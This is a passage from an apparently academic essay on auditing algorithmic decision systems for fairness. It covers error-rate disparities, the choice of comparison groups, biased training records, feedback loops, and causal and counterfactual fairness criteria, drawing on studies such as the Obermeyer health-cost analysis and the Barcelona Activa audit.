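In both groups, each grade is right two thirds of the time, so the grader passes Hinsch's test. But a Buddhist student who writes an A paper has almost no chance of getting an A. Someone who gave every Muslim an A and every Buddhist a B without reading the papers would mark 201 papers in each group correctly, one fewer than this grader.

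Hinsch could reply in two ways. First, he also requires reasonable predictive success, and a grader who barely improves on guessing by religion may not meet that standard. Second, he counts gaps in error rates as a matter of distributive justice, which requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate and that the overall distribution in society be just. He mentions, for example, that a low credit rating can do far more damage to a poor person than to a well-paid professional. The second reply narrows the disagreement, since both sides would then look at both numbers. But a regulator who adopted his criterion as the test of discrimination would have to certify the grader as non-discriminatory unless the grader failed the vaguer requirement of reasonable success. Equal reliability is a useful check on what a flag means, but it seems too weak to be the only check.

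### Counting the checks as well as the errors

All of these measures are usually calculated per decision, which can hide how often the system makes decisions about the same person. Suppose that each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an eligible household, in every group, and that the office checks most households twice a year but those in one district eight times. If the errors are independent, the chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in n checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 2.0 per cent for two checks and 7.7 per cent for eight. Although the false positive rate per check is equal, an eligible family in the heavily checked district is almost four times as likely to face a wrongful investigation during the year.

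Errors often aren't independent. If the program always makes a mistake on the same long surname, repeated checks will produce false alerts for the same 1 per cent of families. The share of families with at least one false alert is then 1 per cent everywhere, but the affected families in the heavily checked district receive eight a year instead of two. Whether or not the errors are independent, the district has four times as many false alerts per family.

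The disparity can be much larger when a system raises an alert after counting enough suspicious coincidences. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. The system compares everyone with 100 indicators and flags anybody who matches at least three. A resident has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching any one indicator in the lightly watched neighbourhood and a 2 per cent chance in the heavily watched one, so the expected number of matches per person is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. This fourfold difference in exposure leads to about 1,400 false alerts in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second, 23 times as many.

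Raising the threshold for everyone makes the ratio worse. With six matches required instead of three, the same model gives one or two false alerts in the lightly watched neighbourhood and about 1,660 in the heavily watched one. Pollanen concludes that only equal surveillance can remove the disparity, and that adjusting thresholds cannot. This is true of a common threshold, but separate thresholds would nearly remove it. Requiring three matches in the first neighbourhood and six in the second would give false alert rates of 1.4 and 1.7 per cent. There is a good argument for doing this, because a person watched more closely will match more indicators by chance, so each match is weaker evidence against her. One neighbourhood would still be watched much more closely than the other, and its residents might resent that even if there were no false alerts.

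An auditor who wants to know who bears the errors should ask how many times the office checked each person and the result of each check, then compare false alerts per person over a fixed period, such as a year. A log of checks is not enough, because it omits everyone the office never checked.

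## How to choose the groups

To compare false alerts per person, an auditor must first sort people into groups, and the office's records allow a huge number of ways to do that. She could compare men with women, one district with another, or people who have long surnames with everyone else. She might also question whether to compare groups at all, since the benefits office owes each payment to a particular household, and a household that wrongly loses its money is no better off if the rest of its group did well.

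### Why compare groups at all?

Young took up this question in *Equality of Whom?* (2001). She accepted that groups matter only because of what happens to their members, but she thought that comparing groups could reveal causes that are hidden when we look at individuals. One person's poverty may come from an accident or from her own decisions. But if Native Americans have the lowest incomes, the highest infant mortality and the least education of any group in the United States, accidents and individual decisions are much less plausible explanations. Young thought we could conclude from such a pattern that the group's members "probably suffer injustice".

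In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, Young explained the idea with an image from the philosopher Marilyn Frye. Someone who examines a birdcage one wire at a time cannot see why the bird doesn't fly away, because no single wire would stop it. Young's example is the division of labour in families, where women do most of the unpaid care, while good jobs are designed for workers who are free forty hours a week all year. Many women therefore earn less and depend on a partner's income, which leaves them and their children at risk of poverty if the couple separates, though each step can look like a personal choice in one woman's life.

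This argument supports comparing some groups and not others. Young distinguished social groups from aggregates, such as the smokers an insurance company groups together to calculate premiums. Members of what she called a structural group have similar positions in the relations and institutions that shape people's opportunities, though some will do well anyway through luck or hard work. Such groups have no sharp borders, and they change. Before the British arrived in what is now New Zealand, nobody there thought of the Maori as one group. *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups*, a critique of her earlier work on oppression, objects that her approach produces arbitrary and inconsistent categories. This is a practical problem for an auditor, who has to assign every claimant to a group.

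An auditor who has only a table of payment errors can see just one of the constraints that may together hold a group back. The minority's sixteenfold risk of losing a payment would be stronger evidence of the injustice Young had in mind if the minority also had worse housing, schools and jobs, but the benefits office has no reason to record those.

### The dispute in health research

Economists who study inequality usually compare individuals, as the Gini coefficient does, whereas epidemiologists usually compare classes, races or other social groups. *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology* (Eyal, 2018) calls this split a "divorce".

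The two methods can give opposite results for the same country. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* (Alonge and Peters, 2015) describes a British example. The Black Report, a study of health and social class, found that the gap in mortality between classes in England and Wales grew steadily from 1955 to 1972. Le Grand and Rabin later examined how much lifespans varied between individuals, regardless of class, and concluded that inequality had fallen over the same period.

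Both findings could be correct. Suppose two classes have two members each. At first, those in the upper class die at 40 and 80, and those in the lower class at 38 and 78. A generation later, the ages are 70 and 80 in the upper class and 60 and 70 in the lower. The difference between the longest and shortest life has shrunk from 42 years to 20, but the gap between the class averages has grown from two years to ten.

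A similar argument arose at the World Health Organization, where Murray, Gakidou and Frenk proposed measuring how health varies among individuals without first grouping them by social position. Braveman, Krieger and Lynch (2000), in *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health*, objected that this gives researchers no clue where to look for an explanation. A gap in mortality between people with more and less education suggests what to investigate next, even though it doesn't prove that education is the cause. They also feared that governments would overlook the needs of people with little political power if nobody routinely published figures about them.

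In their reply, Murray, Gakidou and Frenk pointed out that a researcher who measures inequality only between educational groups will miss any inequality unrelated to education. They wanted to measure the whole distribution first and then use income, education and occupation to explain it. The two sides were closer than their tone suggested, since Braveman and her co-authors had said that the approaches were not mutually exclusive. The World Health Organization does not seem to have settled the matter. In *Scoping review of the World Health Organization’s underlying equity discourses*, Amri, Jessiman-Perreault and colleagues (2021) reviewed 23 publications on its idea of equity and concluded that its views were still ambiguous and contradictory.

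Eyal agrees with the individualists that a gap between groups is not unfair in itself. Japanese-American women live longer than European-American women, he observes, but surely not by oppressing them. He would still measure such gaps, because they are often a sign of discrimination and tend to make individuals more unequal. If a religious minority with low incomes also gets worse housing and worse treatment for chronic pain, the same people keep losing, and some end up very far behind. Someone who cares only about individuals therefore has a reason to object to the thirty errors in group B, provided that group B was already badly off.

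Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, gives a different reason, which suits decision systems rather well. Only individuals matter in the end, but nobody can yet identify many of the individuals whom today's arrangements will affect. The benefits office does not know which minority households will claim in five years, but it can know that they will face a higher risk than other claimants if it keeps its present program. For now, it can describe that risk only by referring to the group.

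### Equal chances across every possible group

Eyal points out that a person's risk as a member of a group depends on how we define the group. A man may have one life expectancy as an Estonian man and another as an educated Estonian man. If the world is deterministic and we kept adding facts until we had included everything that affects how long he lives, his chance of surviving the year would become either 0 or 100 per cent.

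*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (Cangiotti and Loi, 2022) considers the requirement that people who deserve the same treatment have the same chance of getting it, whatever their other traits. It proves that among procedures that make mistakes, only a lottery or a procedure that treats everybody alike can guarantee this for every possible trait.

Their main example is a criminal trial. Write J for what the defendant deserves (J = 1 if innocent, J = 0 if guilty) and U for the verdict (U = 1 for acquittal, U = 0 for conviction). The proof is short:

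1. If the procedure is deterministic, some set of facts settles the verdict. Call it X, with X = 1 when the facts lead to acquittal and X = 0 when they lead to conviction. X includes whatever makes a difference, even the temperature of the courtroom or whether the judge is hungry.
2. If the procedure makes mistakes, X and J do not always match. Suppose that some innocent defendants have X = 0 and others have X = 1.
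3. Then P(U = 0 | J = 1, X = 0) = 1 and P(U = 0 | J = 1, X = 1) = 0. The first group of innocent people is certain to be convicted, and the second is certain to go free.
4. X is not the same as innocence, so by the definition above it is a trait that should make no difference. The procedure is therefore unfair to the innocent people with X = 0.

The same reasoning applies to guilty defendants if the court convicts some of them and acquits others. A court that never convicted an innocent person would be fair to the innocent, but it would still be unfair among the guilty if it let some of them go. (Cangiotti and Loi set aside perverse procedures. A court that convicted all the innocent and acquitted all the guilty would also treat equals alike.)

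The program that fails on long surnames, for example, has equal error rates in groups A and B, but a higher error rate for people with long surnames than for everybody else. Any deterministic program that makes mistakes has a group like this, made up of the people whose features lead it to the wrong answer. The group's description may be far more complicated than "long surname", and it may fit only one person.

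The proof does not apply to a coin toss, because no fact about the defendant settles the verdict in advance, but a coin toss gives innocent and guilty people the same chance of conviction. Adding a little randomness to an ordinary program does not help much. If the benefits office drew lots and stopped payments to only half of the households its program flagged, an eligible household would face a 50 per cent risk of losing its payments if flagged and no risk otherwise, so the flagged group could still complain. Even the coin toss is an exception only if we leave the forces acting on the coin out of the description. Cangiotti and Loi accept that the toss counts as deterministic once those forces are included.

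The proof more or less defines a group by the mistakes and then finds the mistakes in that group. One might object to this, but it is enough to rule out the tempting principle that no trait unrelated to merit may ever affect a person's chances. No real office could satisfy that principle without ignoring the evidence.

A better objection is that X is not arbitrary, because in a reasonably good court the facts that lead to acquittal are more common among the innocent. Cangiotti and Loi answer that sex might also be correlated with guilt, yet most people would think it unfair to decide verdicts by sex. So a correlation with what people deserve is not enough to make a trait acceptable. Something else must explain why sex is a worse basis for a verdict than a fingerprint, but they do not say what. One could respond to their result by dropping group fairness and minimising injustice overall, but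 they would prefer a separate theory of which groups count.

### Defending a list of groups

Without an agreed theory of that kind, an auditor has to give reasons for the groups she compares. One reason is that the law lists them, which is often enough for a lawyer. Young's argument provides another for groups such as races, classes and people with disabilities, whose members often face obstacles in several areas of life at once. It doesn't support comparing people by length of surname, unless long surnames are common in a group of that kind.

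The familiar categories can also be too coarse. In one of Eyal's examples, a town discriminates against people who speak Spanish. Latinos there will do worse on average, but Portuguese-speaking Brazilians may not be harmed at all. An auditor who recorded only "Latino" would understate the harm to Spanish speakers and attribute some of it to people who were never affected. Eyal also reports that race and postcode together identify clusters of ill health in the United States better than race alone. Braveman and her colleagues judge a category by whether it helps to explain and improve people's health. This is a sensible standard for audits too, although auditors often can't apply it until after they have compared the groups.

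An auditor also should not ignore a gap just because the group has no social meaning. Lyon imagines a society where people with surnames from A to M have higher incomes than those from N to Z by coincidence. If an auditor found a similar gap in an office's payments, she should check whether the office processes claims in alphabetical order until its monthly budget runs out. If it does, the office has a fault to correct, even though nobody would call people with surnames from N to Z an oppressed group.

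### The Barcelona Activa audit

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) shows how much the choice of groups can alter an audit's result. The paper audits the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. Staff there search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, review the profiles it returns and send shortlists to employers. The data covered about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

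Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less even once Galdón-Clavell divided the candidates and vacancies further:

| Share of candidates shortlisted | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
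| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Three of these ratios fail the four-fifths rule, the audit's benchmark. The table omits people aged 55 and over because the data contained almost none, although they make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Either the service does not reach them or somebody removed them from the records. Comparing rates would not have revealed their absence.

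Galdón-Clavell presents the contrast as evidence that overall parity can hide unequal treatment. It does show that, but the difference is partly because the overall figure measures hiring and the others measure shortlisting. Shortlisting was unequal overall too, with men's rate about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's in 2017 and 1.3 points higher in 2022. The hiring figure is also weaker evidence of parity than it seems. The two percentages imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 of men's, and with nearly half a million entries, a gap of that size would not be statistically significant only if very few entries had ended in a job. Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect results from employers after it sends them a shortlist.

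The audit measured selection rates, not errors. The data did not include qualifications, skills or work experience, so nobody can tell which candidates deserved to be shortlisted. Galdón-Clavell therefore treats the gaps in selection rates as signs of possible unfairness and does not claim to know whether they came from the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates.

Missing data make some of the results harder to interpret. Gender is missing from 24 per cent of records. If that meant 24 per cent of the 497,000 entries, about 378,000 would have a recorded gender, yet the audit also gives figures of more than 240,000 each for men and women. Perhaps the two counts refer to different things, such as people and entries. The figures for origin also seem inconsistent. The audit lists 242 candidates from outside the EU and reports that the agency forwarded 0.077 per cent of them to employers,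 which would be less than a fifth of one person.

Non-binary candidates have the lowest ratio of any gender, 0.295. Staff shortlisted 3.51 per cent of them, compared with 11.89 per cent of men. But this rate is based on only ten shortlistings out of 285. If the 285 were independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 6 per cent, still well below the men's. If they are entries rather than separate people, as the size of the other groups suggests, a few people who each appeared dozens of times could account for most of them, and the estimate would be much less certain. Galdón-Clavell calls the finding indicative and adds that fear of discrimination may have kept some candidates from disclosing their gender.

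### Overlapping groups

The women aged 46–55 are an example of an overlapping group, and the gap for them is wider than for women at any other age in the audit. In principle, a system can pass every comparison by a single trait and still treat such groups very differently. Suppose that an office has 1,000 eligible claimants in each of four groups and wrongly refuses these shares:

| | Women | Men | All |
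|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Majority | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Minority women are nine times as likely as minority men to lose their money, but an auditor who compared only women with men, and then the minority with the majority, would find no gap. Real errors seldom cancel out completely, but partial cancelling is enough to hide a serious problem.

Testing every combination of characteristics can produce many false alarms, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups and three income bands make 120 subgroups. If an auditor compares each subgroup with everybody else at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she should expect about six false alarms from a system with no real differences. Even with 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

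She can guard against this by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 120 tests, a difference would then count only if chance alone would produce one that large less than about once in 2,400 tests. But she will also miss more of the real differences. She can miss fewer by naming a few groups in advance, with reasons, and testing those at the usual level. She can still search the other combinations for surprises, but should check anything she finds against new cases, such as the following year's. The correction doesn't address Cangiotti and Loi's result, because the error rates of the groups in their proof really do differ. Someone who searches through enough traits will always find a group that the system fails, so she also needs a reason to think that the group matters.

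### How many people are enough?

To compare two error rates, p₁ and p₂, an auditor can estimate the number of people she needs in each group with a standard formula, in which p̄ is the average of the two rates:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To distinguish an error rate of 10 per cent from one of 5 per cent, she needs about 435 people per group. With only 100 per group, she would miss the difference roughly three times out of four, so she could conclude very little from a result of "no significant difference". Distinguishing 6 per cent from 5 per cent takes about 8,200 people per group. With the correction for 120 tests, even distinguishing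 10 per cent from 5 per cent takes about 1,060 per group.

These numbers include only the people whom the error could affect. For false negatives at the benefits office, those are the ineligible households, which make up 5 per cent of claimants. The auditor would need about 8,700 claimants in each group to find 435 ineligible households, but the minority group has only 2,000 claimants. It includes 1,900 eligible households, which is plenty for studying false positives.

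In very large samples, by contrast, even differences that hardly matter can be statistically significant. With 240,000 independent entries for each sex, a difference between shortlisting rates of 11.8 and 12.0 per cent would be. An auditor should therefore report the size of each gap and the range of values consistent with the data, as well as whether the gap is statistically significant. For a small group, she can combine several years of records if the system has not changed in that time. If the group has only thirty members, she can read every file.

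## How to trace unequal errors to their causes

Even when an auditor has compared enough people to be sure that one group suffers more errors, she still has to find the cause, because different faults need different repairs. It makes sense to start with the records she has been treating as the truth, because if those are wrong, she does not yet know whether there is a gap. She can then check the predictors, which are the facts about people that the system uses to work out its answer, and after that the cut-off at which staff act on the answer. Finally, she can examine the social conditions that made the groups' records differ.

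### Records that stand in for the truth

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 benefit claimants, 50 of whom commit fraud. The office investigates a random 10 per cent of group A and a random 40 per cent of group B, and its investigators always recognise fraud. The files will contain about 5 fraud cases from group A and 20 from group B. Anyone who relies on the files will think that people in group B are four times as likely to cheat.

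Now suppose that a program flags 100 people in each group. In both groups it catches 30 of the 50 fraudsters and wrongly flags 70 honest people. If the investigators ignored the flags when they chose their cases, the auditor can expect these results:

| | True figures, either group | Group A's files | Group B's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud cases | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Fraud cases flagged | 30 | 3 | 12 |
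| Flags that are right | 30% | 3% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 7.4% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The program works equally well for both groups, but its flags look four times as reliable in group B. An auditor who compared reliability would conclude that the office was acting on weaker evidence against group A. The false positive rates are also wrong, because the files count undetected fraudsters as honest people whom the program wrongly flagged. Only the false negative rates are right, because the office chose whom to investigate at random.

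A score can be perfectly calibrated against such files and still misstate the true risk. If the true risk is 5 per cent for everyone, but the files record cases for only 0.5 per cent of group A and 2 per cent of group B, then giving everyone their group's recorded rate as a score matches the files exactly. An office that investigated anyone scoring above 1 per cent would then investigate everyone in group B and nobody in group A.

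Many offices check only the people their program flags for fraud. The fraudsters it misses never enter the files, so the recorded false negative rate is zero in both groups, even if the program missed 20 people in one and 45 in the other. Similarly, banks never learn which of the applicants they refused would have repaid.

If the office knows how it chose its cases, the auditor can correct for this. She counts each case found in group A as ten and each case in group B as two and a half, which gives 50 in both. But investigators usually start with whoever looks most suspicious, and multiplying by ten would then exaggerate the amount of fraud. Investigating a random sample of each group, including people who were not flagged, is safer. With 400 people per group, she would expect to find about 20 cases in each and could estimate the true rate at roughly 3 to 7 per cent. However, the office would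 have to investigate about 760 honest people, most of whom it had no reason to suspect.

### Feedback

The files also affect whom the office investigates next. Suppose it can carry out 500 investigations a year and divides them in proportion to the previous year's cases. With 5 cases from group A and 20 from group B, it will again investigate 100 people in group A and 400 in group B, and on average it will again find 5 and 20. The imbalance can last indefinitely, whatever started it, and each year's figures will seem to confirm it. If the office instead moves 50 investigations a year to the group with more recorded cases, it will stop investigating group A altogether in the third year, and every new case will then come from group B.

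Police forces can create the same loop. *Evidence Without Injustice* notes that extra patrols lead to more recorded crime, which then seems to justify extra patrols.

The benefits office could break the loop by dividing the number of fraud cases it finds by the number of investigations. Five cases out of 100 and 20 out of 400 are both 5 per cent. But this remedy also depends on random selection. If investigators always begin with the most suspicious files, their success rate will tend to fall as they check more people. Group B could then have the lower rate even though fraud is equally common in both groups.

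### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

An accurate record can still measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found an example in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They obtained the program's inputs and scores from a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later health and costs. The data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

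The program used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the care programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Because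 the hospital spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, an accurate prediction of costs was bound to underestimate how ill black patients were.

To measure the effect, they simulated a selection in which healthier white patients above the threshold gave up their places to sicker black patients below it, until the two were equally ill at the margin. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained three new programs on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores:

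| Outcome predicted | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of costs nearly doubled the share of black patients. It also made the program about a quarter worse at finding expensive patients, but that matters only if the aim is to save money.

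The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Doctors did much less to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their own significance test the difference could easily be due to chance. The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect record of illness, because it includes only conditions that have been diagnosed. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap in health may have been larger.

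### Distorted records and real differences

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), a paper on predicting crime, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson separates two explanations for a racial gap in predictions. One is that the records or the predictive process distort what happened. The other is that the event really was more common in one group. Most criminal justice tools actually predict arrest, because nobody knows who committed most crimes. According to FBI figures for 2017, police made arrests that cleared 45.6 per cent of the violent offences and 17.6 per cent of the property offences known to them. Many other crimes never came to their attention.

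Marijuana arrests are her example of distortion. Black and white Americans use the drug at about the same rate, but police have arrested black people for it far more often. Financial crime is more likely to show a real difference. White men commit a disproportionate share of it, which she attributes to their holding most of the powerful jobs in finance. She insists that such differences come from people's circumstances and are not evidence of an inborn tendency to crime.

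The remedy also depends on the cause. If arrests misrepresent crime, designers should predict something that represents it better, or make no prediction if no better record exists. If the groups really differ, changing the program can remove the gap only by discarding accurate information. Mayson describes an experiment in which the criminologist Richard Berk adjusted data on juvenile offenders so that a program would predict rearrest for violent crime equally often for both races. The program then missed 92 per cent of such rearrests among white juveniles and 98 per cent among black ones. Since most violent crime is between people of the same race, the missed cases would have harmed black victims disproportionately.

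In such cases, Mayson would change what the authorities do with the prediction, for example by offering a high-risk defendant support instead of jailing him. She admits that distortion and real difference can be impossible to separate. A dataset can contain both, so proof that police over-arrest one group does not establish that the group offends at the same rate as everyone else.

### Predictors and cut-offs

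The same predictor can mean different things in different groups. Mayson worked as a public defender in New Orleans, where police arrested black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests were hardly evidence of anything. A white man with three arrests was unusual and probably presented a higher risk. A program that ignored race would overestimate the black man's risk and underestimate the white man's. An auditor can check for this by comparing later outcomes for people in each group who had the same number of arrests, as long as the outcome isn't another arrest.

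She can also examine how the program weighs its predictors. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure based on the idea that a program should reach its predictions in similar ways for similar people in two groups. The measure pairs 100 people from one group with the most similar people from the other. A standard technique called SHAP divides each person's prediction into the contributions of inputs such as income or age. A statistical test then compares the two sets of contributions. The score is the test's p-value, which is close to 0 if the groups' explanations clearly differ and close to 1 if they look alike.

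Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on seven datasets, including COMPAS, and then retrained it with a penalty for treating similar people differently. The average process score rose from 0.16 to 0.92, and accuracy fell from 84.4 to 83.5 per cent. The average gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions narrowed from 19 percentage points to 12. On COMPAS, the process score also improved, but the gap grew from 24 to 26 points.

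In further experiments, they varied the bias in the data and in the process separately:

| Data | Training | Gap in positive predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no bias | Towards a fair process | 0.2 to 5.3 |
| Biased | Towards a fair process | 0.4 to 26.1 |
| Little or no bias | Towards an unfair process | 12.4 to 46.6 |
| Biased | Towards an unfair process | 14.6 to 34.2 |

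Biases in the same direction added up, and opposite biases could cancel out. Models trained to equalise the groups' shares of positive predictions generally did so by favouring the disadvantaged group, and their process scores stayed near zero or fell.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the process has a stronger influence than the data, but this result depends on how much bias they put into each. A high p-value on their measure can mean that the test had too few pairs to detect a difference. The measure also compares people who already have similar files. If segregation has put most of a minority in one district and the program penalises everyone who lives there, similar people still get similar explanations.

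The cut-off is easier to examine. The auditor can recalculate the error rates at several cut-offs, and if one group does worse at all of them, moving the cut-off will not solve the problem. She should also check whether staff apply the official cut-off in the same way everywhere. Mayson cites Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, where judges in rural, mostly white counties responded to risk scores differently from judges in urban counties with more black residents. As a result, introducing risk assessment disproportionately benefited white defendants.

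### Causal equal protection

An auditor with sound records may still want to know whether belonging to a group raises a person's risk of an error. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) argue that she cannot learn this from error rates. They use criminal trials as their example and leave open how far the argument extends to other decisions.

Suppose courts treat youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes. Muslims are younger than Christians on average in one county and older in another. Innocent Muslims will be convicted at a higher rate than innocent Christians in the first county and at a lower rate in the second. If unequal rates proved religious bias, the same court system would be biased against Muslims in the first county and against Christians in the second.

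Equal rates can also hide a bias. Imagine a jury that is prejudiced against black defendants, in a place where prosecutors charge white people only on strong evidence but charge black people on weak evidence too. With some invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Innocent defendants | Number tried | Wrongly convicted |
|---|---|---|
| White, strong evidence | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Black, strong evidence | 100 | 40 (40%) |
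| Black, weak evidence | 200 | 20 (10%) |

The jury convicts 60 of 300 innocent defendants in each group. But when the evidence is strong, it is twice as likely to convict an innocent black defendant as an innocent white one. This disparity doesn't show in the totals because the prosecutors are biased and bring many black people to trial on hardly any evidence.

Di Bello and colleagues propose a principle that they call causal equal protection:

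Pr(convicted | do(minority), do(innocent)) = Pr(convicted | do(majority), do(innocent))

In words, an innocent defendant must face the same probability of conviction whichever group we assign them to. Without the "do", this would be the usual requirement of equal false positive rates. The "do" represents an imagined intervention in which we set a person's group and let everything that depends on it, such as income or address, change too. We hold the person's innocence fixed to exclude any influence the group has on conviction through guilt.

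If discrimination makes people poor and poverty leads some of them to steal, their fingerprints will turn up at more crime scenes. A court that convicts on the fingerprints satisfies the principle, although the society is unjust. Fingerprints are diagnostic evidence because the crime causes them. A violent childhood is predictive evidence, which comes before the crime and makes it more likely. If segregation exposes minority children to more violence, and courts count this exposure as evidence of guilt, innocent members of the minority face a higher risk of conviction because of their group, which violates the principle.

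Diagnostic evidence can also violate the principle, for instance when witnesses always tell the truth but will testify only against black people. The problem is subtler if segregation makes black people live nearer to high-crime areas, because honest witnesses then more often see innocent black people near the scene. Di Bello and colleagues would still allow eyewitness testimony but would give the same testimony less weight against a black defendant, so the principle sometimes requires a court to take race into account.

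Suppose witnesses see 80 per cent of culprits near the scene, 10 per cent of innocent white residents and 20 per cent of innocent black residents. A guilty white defendant is then eight times as likely to have been seen there as an innocent one, but a guilty black defendant is only four times as likely. The testimony is therefore weaker evidence against a black defendant, though discounting it for that reason need not make the risks of wrongful conviction exactly equal.

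A more serious difficulty is that the principle concerns the group's total influence, so opposite biases can cancel out. If some judges are too harsh on innocent black defendants and others are too lenient, their average risk may be the same as white defendants' even though no judge treats the two groups alike. *Classification Parity, Causal Equal Protection and Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), a short earlier paper by the same authors, also allows other considerations, such as accuracy, to outweigh the principle.

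### Can anyone vary race alone?

Applying the principle requires a causal model, and it is rarely possible to tell from data alone which model is right. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend experiments where they are possible. For example, a researcher could send doctors two patient profiles that differ only in the patient's name, using one name common among Americans of Chinese descent and another common among Americans of African descent. But few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so such an experiment can miss much of the discrimination.

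*Evidence Without Injustice* discusses a deeper objection from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. They argue that where people live, which schools they attend and what jobs they can get are part of what race is in a racially divided society. It therefore makes no sense to ask what would have happened if somebody's race had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

In its simplest form, this objection does not apply to causal equal protection, because the imagined intervention lets income and address change along with race. It is harder to answer the deeper point that if living in a segregated district is part of what it is to be black in a certain city, race and address are not separate things, one of which causes the other. *Evidence Without Injustice* accepts the objection, although its three authors also proposed causal equal protection. They reply by imagining the removal of an unjust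 practice instead of a change in anyone's race.

A critic could object that this is no easier, because taking segregation out of American history would change nearly everything. The authors answer that some causal connections clearly do not depend on injustice, such as how a camera records light or how the body breaks down a drug. They concede that nobody can be certain what a just society would be like, but think reasonable confidence is enough. In a just society, an eyewitness could surely still recognise someone, but a postcode would probably no longer predict whether a person repays loans.

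### Would the evidence survive in a just society?

The resulting test, which they call counterfactual independence, has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Determine whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice, in Young's wide sense.
3. If it is, consider a similar world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome there.
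4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

The authors' main example compares two ways of deciding where to send police. One program uses past crime figures to predict which neighbourhoods will have more crime. After someone reports a violent crime, the other scans footage from cameras spread evenly over the city. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods and expose innocent residents there to more mistaken stops and arrests. The authors think the predictive program would still seem worse even if the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on its predictions, so that the false positive rates became equal.

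They argue that past crime figures predict crime partly because discriminatory lending and segregation led to poor schools, unemployment and concentrated poverty. Without those policies, they say, the location of past crimes would be a poor guide to future ones, while a camera would still show what happened in front of it. Some crime predictions pass the test. Even in a just society, railway stations would attract pickpockets because they are crowded, and several burglaries on one block in a week would be a sign of more to come. They think COMPAS probably fails because past arrests, address and employment reflect disadvantages that a just society would not have.

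The test can also distinguish between medical predictions whose origins are equally unjust. Suppose that diabetes makes a drug less effective, and that poor neighbourhoods have more diabetes because healthy food is hard to get there. A diabetes diagnosis passes the test because the drug would work less well in diabetic patients anywhere. Unstable housing may also predict that treatment will fail, but only because patients miss appointments or cannot store the medicine properly, so housing does not pass the test. A hospital can reduce those obstacles, for example by arranging transport, but transport would not make the drug work better in a diabetic patient.

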